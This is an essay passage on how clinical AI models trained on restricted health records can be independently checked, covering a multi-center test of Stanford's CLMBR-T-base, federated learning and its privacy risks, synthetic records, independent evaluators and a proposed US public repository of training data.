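Stanford's gated release of CLMBR-T-base makes this kind of test easier because approved users can run the checkpoint on their own patients' records. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) tested it on records from the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto and on MIMIC-IV, a dataset from Boston. The median age was 7 in the Toronto group and 56 in the Boston group.

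The team predicted eight outcomes, including death in hospital, a long stay, readmission within 30 days and several abnormal blood results. They used the Stanford model unchanged to summarise each patient's history, then fitted a simple formula to predict each outcome from the summaries. They repeated this after training the model further on local records. For comparison, they trained two kinds of model on local records alone. One used gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, and the other was an EHR model trained from scratch.

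| Model | Average AUROC, Toronto | Average AUROC, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, local records only | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, trained further on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| EHR model trained from scratch on local records | 0.899 | 0.848 |

The unchanged model's lead over gradient boosting was not statistically significant at either hospital, but its lead after further training was. Gradient boosting still predicted long stays best at both hospitals.

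The largest benefit was that hospitals needed less local data. When the team trained the Stanford model further on only 10% of the Toronto records, or 40% of the Boston ones, it performed about as well as a model trained from scratch on all of that hospital's records. After this further training, 128 labelled examples of an outcome were enough to match the average accuracy of gradient boosting trained on every available example. This could greatly help a hospital too small to train its own EHR model, but only because Stanford had already trained the model on its own, much larger collection.

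Only the second row of the table is a test of the checkpoint that Stanford released. Further training changes the weights, so the third row shows how useful the checkpoint is as a starting point. The model did not recognise many local codes and processed 51% fewer coded events than the local EHR model in Toronto and 31% fewer in Boston, so some of its errors may come from differences in coding.

Several of the researchers worked at Stanford, so this was not an independent test either. Outsiders can repeat much of the Boston half because they can apply for both MIMIC-IV and the checkpoint, but whether they can repeat the Toronto half depends on the hospital. A later study, *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, used a US-trained model to predict length of stay at an Italian hospital. Length of stay is a demanding outcome because it depends on how a hospital is organised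 as well as how ill its patients are.

### Who gets to do the checking

Restrictions also affect who can take part in research. Charpignon and colleagues examined papers on AI in critical care from 2010 to 2022, comparing 2,307 that used MIMIC or eICU, a similar American database, with 2,912 that relied on private datasets. Among papers with usable information, 10.1% of the MIMIC and eICU papers had at least one author in a low- or middle-income country, compared with 6.2% of the private-data papers. Among US-based authors, 8.6% in the MIMIC and eICU group worked at minority-serving institutions, compared with 5.6% in the private-data group. Women made up a slightly smaller share of authors in the MIMIC and eICU group, at 27.8% compared with 30.8%.

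The researchers could not identify many authors' countries. When they assumed that no paper with missing information had an author in a poorer country, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The comparison also cannot show that access caused the difference, or that more varied teams find more mistakes. People without data from their own hospital have little choice but to use a shared dataset.

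Charpignon and colleagues call MIMIC and eICU "open", but users of both need PhysioNet's approval. Their study is therefore better evidence for preferring light controls to private ownership than for removing controls altogether. It does not show the effects of controls as heavy as NIH's.

In comments from March 2026, AMIA asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments, which would make results easier to check without making the data public. It also asked for investment in repositories and their staff, and asked NIH to avoid prescriptive security standards that burden institutions with few resources.

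Someone who checks a paper's results two years later needs the same version of the records, the same code and software, and preferably the original checkpoint. NIH currently requires teams to give up generative models trained on its controlled genomic data when their projects close, yet it also describes sharing research results as key to reproducible science. An archive inside the controlled environment, where later reviewers could examine old models, would reduce this conflict.

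### Sending the model to the data

The Danish test shows how a model can be tested on patient records that cannot leave the institution holding them. Delphi-2M's weights would fill less than 9 megabytes, while the Danish records involved 11.5 million diagnoses. The host receives the model, runs it on its own patients' records, and releases only summary results. Others can use these results to judge how accurate the model is for that population, but not to check whether the developers calculated their original figures correctly.

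Sending a model checkpoint to a data host for testing protects the host's patients if someone checks the results before they leave. It puts the patients in the training data at risk, because the host could test the checkpoint for traces of them, and everyone on the host's project staff must be trusted not to. This approach also fails where the host does not allow models in, as is the case at UK LLC.

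### Federated learning

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends the changed weights to a central server. The server combines them, usually giving larger hospitals more influence, and sends the result back for another round. If a hospital with 10,000 patients arrives at 0.30 for one weight and a hospital with 30,000 arrives at 0.50, the combined value is

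(10,000 × 0.30 + 30,000 × 0.50) ÷ 40,000 = 0.45.

The same network of hospitals can test a finished model by having each hospital run it on local patients and report a score. Comparing the scores shows whether accuracy holds up across hospitals. An outside critic still has to persuade the members to run the test. If one hospital reports a surprisingly low score, nobody elsewhere can open its records to find out why, and the hospital may not notice if it made a mistake in preparing its data.

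The main privacy risk comes from the weights that the hospitals exchange during training. In *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance in Academic Medical Centers*, McWeeney (2026) warns that an attacker who controls one hospital's system may be able to reconstruct other hospitals' data, or corrupt the shared model by feeding it false records. Someone with access to the central server could also try to infer patients' data. McWeeney considers a malicious insider unlikely and is more concerned about federations with outside organisations.

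The framework would require differential privacy, encryption that allows calculations on encrypted numbers, or both for sensitive data and complex models. It also calls for tests of memorisation before and after training. These are reasonable precautions, but McWeeney presents the framework as a guide and has not validated it as a way of measuring risk. Its main example is NVIDIA software, and one contributor works for the company.

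### Synthetic records

Delphi-2M's developers also trained a version of the model entirely on 400,000 synthetic histories generated by the original. That version's average AUROC on real held-out participants was 0.74, about 0.03 below the original's. This suggests that good synthetic records keep much of what a model needs to learn. The public set is much smaller, which is one reason Duarte and colleagues could not expect similar accuracy.

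Synthetic records let outsiders check that code runs and compare training methods, but they are much less useful for checking a model's accuracy. If an outsider tested Delphi-2M on histories that Delphi-2M had generated, a good score would mainly show that the model's predictions were consistent with its own output. The synthetic histories would also reproduce the model's errors, which a critic with only synthetic data might never discover. For example, Delphi-2M learned to underestimate early deaths because UK Biobank recruited most volunteers between the ages of 40 and 70, so nobody in it died before joining.

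Someone with access to the real records has to compare the synthetic records with them and report the differences. They should also look for copies of real patients' data, which image generators have produced in large numbers. Delphi-2M's developers found no sign of unusual similarity between its synthetic records and real ones, but a generator trained on a few hundred people with a rare disease would need its own test.

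### Independent evaluators

A data holder could instead give an independent evaluator the code, the records and the checkpoint. Of these approaches, only this one allows a full reproduction without giving the records to everyone who doubts the result. PhysioNet's competition organisers already do something similar when they retrain entrants' models.

In the Northgate example, the second team could ask an evaluator to remove the late billing codes and run the analysis again. The evaluator would publish the new AUROC without showing the second team any patient records. But the second team would have to trust the evaluator's work and know in advance what to ask for, and researchers often find mistakes while looking through data for something else.

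The evaluator should be free to publish unwelcome findings, and the first team should not choose which questions the evaluator accepts. If Northgate pays for the work, it should have no veto over the result. Privacy risk remains because one more group can see the records, but a small group working in a secure research environment is much easier to supervise than hundreds of separate downloads. The evaluation would also need funding, and a hospital has little reason to pay for testing a paper it is already satisfied with.

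### A public repository of training data

The US health department has studied a broader solution, a public repository of de-identified and synthetic health records for training AI. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and staff from the department's planning office, ASPE, wrote two reports on how to govern such a repository. The reports came out in July 2026 and do not state official policy. ASPE's *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026) draws on 34 sources and suggests two levels of access. Anyone could use low-risk data, while more sensitive records, such as those of people with rare diseases, would require an application and a data use agreement.

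Such a repository would help most with reproduction. If a team trained its model on the repository's data and published its code, another team could retrain the model and look for mistakes. Researchers could also compare several models on the same records. The repository would not help with papers based on data held elsewhere, including Delphi-2M's. It would also be a poor source of new test patients, since later models may already have trained on their records.

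ASPE acknowledges that some risk of re-identification would remain in large clinical datasets. With open access, the repository could not track who used the data or why. Controlled access would rely partly on users reporting their own breaches and could exclude smaller institutions. The report leaves it to the repository's owners to decide when users may download records and when they must work in a secure environment, a choice that would strongly affect both risk and cost.

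The companion report, *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, 2026), asks contributors to explain how they obtained patients' consent and how they told patients that AI developers would use their records. Many hospitals could say only that an ethics committee had waived consent. Synthetic datasets would need clear labels, a description of their known biases, and a comparison with the real records before entering the repository.

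Under the framework, the repository would also keep version histories to help people find the exact data behind an old paper. But its agreements with contributing hospitals would limit how long it could keep each dataset. If it had to remove a hospital's records after five years, nobody could use the repository to reproduce the papers based on them. The agreements could avoid this by letting the repository keep an archived copy that only people checking published results may use.
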